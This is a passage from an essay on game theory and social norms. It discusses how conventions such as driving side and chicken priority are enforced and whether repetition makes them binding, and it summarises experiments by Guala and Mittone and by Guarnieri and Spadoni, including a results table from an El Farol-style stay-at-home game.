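The type of game also affects who would enforce the rule. Drivers on the wrong side of the road endanger themselves as well as others, so nearly everyone supports enforcement and few people need it. In chicken, a driver who goes out of turn gets 5 instead of 2 if the other backs down. Enforcement matters more there, but only the driver with priority gains from it. That driver is present when the breach occurs, but bystanders would have to go to some trouble to punish it, and each would rather leave this to somebody else.

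If position determines priority, everyone has priority about half the time and so has some interest in defending the rule. If group membership determines it, as in the example of red and blue cars, only red drivers have a reason to enforce "red goes first" in chicken, because blue drivers gain whenever a red driver fails to claim priority. At the crossroads, however, a blue driver who has stopped for a red one loses 2 if the red driver hesitates. An unfair rule can therefore meet both of Sugden's conditions, and blue drivers might come to regard it as binding even though a rule based on position would serve them better.

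### Does repetition make a convention binding?

An experimenter could test whether people feel bound by a convention by letting it form and then making it profitable to break. If the driving-side game offered a bonus of 3 for keeping to the wrong side, players who cared only about their payoffs would switch, while players who felt bound by the convention might not.

In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) report experimental support for an idea they trace to David Hume, that conventions naturally tend to become norms. They find that this change increases compliance and keeps behaviour stable when incentives change, even if punishment is unlikely. In a working paper, *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms*, they distinguish the influence of fairness norms from outside the game, which help to sustain a convention, from the normative power that the convention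 itself acquires with repetition.

Equilibrium alone cannot explain why people would keep to a convention after it stopped benefiting them. But persistence does not prove that they feel obliged, since they might just be used to the action. Guala and Mittone themselves say that habit holds people together. Players might also be reluctant to let down partners who rely on them, which is closer to what Bicchieri means by a normative expectation. Evidence that players blamed or punished others for deviating would distinguish obligation from habit more clearly.

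The working paper's conventions arose in simple coordination games. It would be harder for repetition to create a sense of obligation in an anti-coordination game with fixed roles, because some people would have to feel bound to accept the worse role every time.

### Whether to stay at home

In *Norms and anti-coordination*, Guarnieri and Spadoni (2024) studied norms in a game where people should not all do the same thing. It is a small version of the El Farol bar problem, in which a bar is enjoyable only if it isn't too crowded. Three people each choose to stay at home or go out. Staying at home pays 20 pence. Going out pays 40 pence if no more than two people go, and nothing if all three do. In each pure equilibrium, two people go out and one stays at home. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes out with a probability of 71 per cent.

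In the first of two online studies, 324 people in Britain answered questions about the game before learning that they would play it. Half guessed what most players in another group would do. The other half said which choice was right, and guessed what most people would consider right. Everyone then played once.

| Belief | Number of people | Share who went out |
|---|---|---|
| Most others will stay at home | 102 | 24% |
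| Most others will go out | 60 | 83% |
| Staying at home is right | 110 | 20% |
| Going out is right | 52 | 88% |
| Most others think staying at home is right | 82 | 35% |
| Most others think going out is right | 80 | 49% |

(The paper's own table swaps the sizes of the first two groups, which does not fit its other figures.)

People mostly did what they thought was right and what they expected others to do. Their guesses about what others considered right split almost evenly and had no clear effect on their choices. By Bicchieri's criteria, there was little sign of a social norm, although most people had a personal one.

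People copied what they expected of others, which is odd in a game that rewards being different. If a share *x* of the population goes out, going out pays 40(1 − *x*²) pence on average, which is more than 20 as long as *x* is below 71 per cent. Someone who expected a modest majority to go out was therefore right to go too. But someone who expected most people to stay at home could have earned at least 30 pence on average by going out, and three quarters of these people stayed at home for 20. They may have been cautious, or thought it selfish to go. They may also have assumed that others would choose as they did, in which case their preference produced the expectation. The study cannot separate these explanations.

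In the second study, 975 other people played the game, some after learning what participants in the first study had expected. Without this information, 47 per cent went out. The figure fell to 37 per cent when people learned that earlier participants expected most others to go out, as expected if people want to avoid a crowd. It fell to 35 per cent when they learned that earlier participants thought most people considered staying at home right. The opposite messages made no statistically significant difference. People therefore responded differently to information about others' expectations than to their own expectations.

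The choice of story may have affected the results. Guarnieri and Spadoni ran the studies between October 2021 and January 2022, when the pandemic had given staying at home a moral meaning it might otherwise have lacked. They also matched people at random, gave them no feedback between rounds and assigned no roles. The only simple rules available required everyone to do the same thing, and if everyone obeyed, each person would earn 20 pence or nothing. In an equilibrium with two people out and one at home, they would average 33 pence. A group that met every week could reach that average by having members take turns staying at home, but the experiment did not test whether people would feel bound by such a rule.
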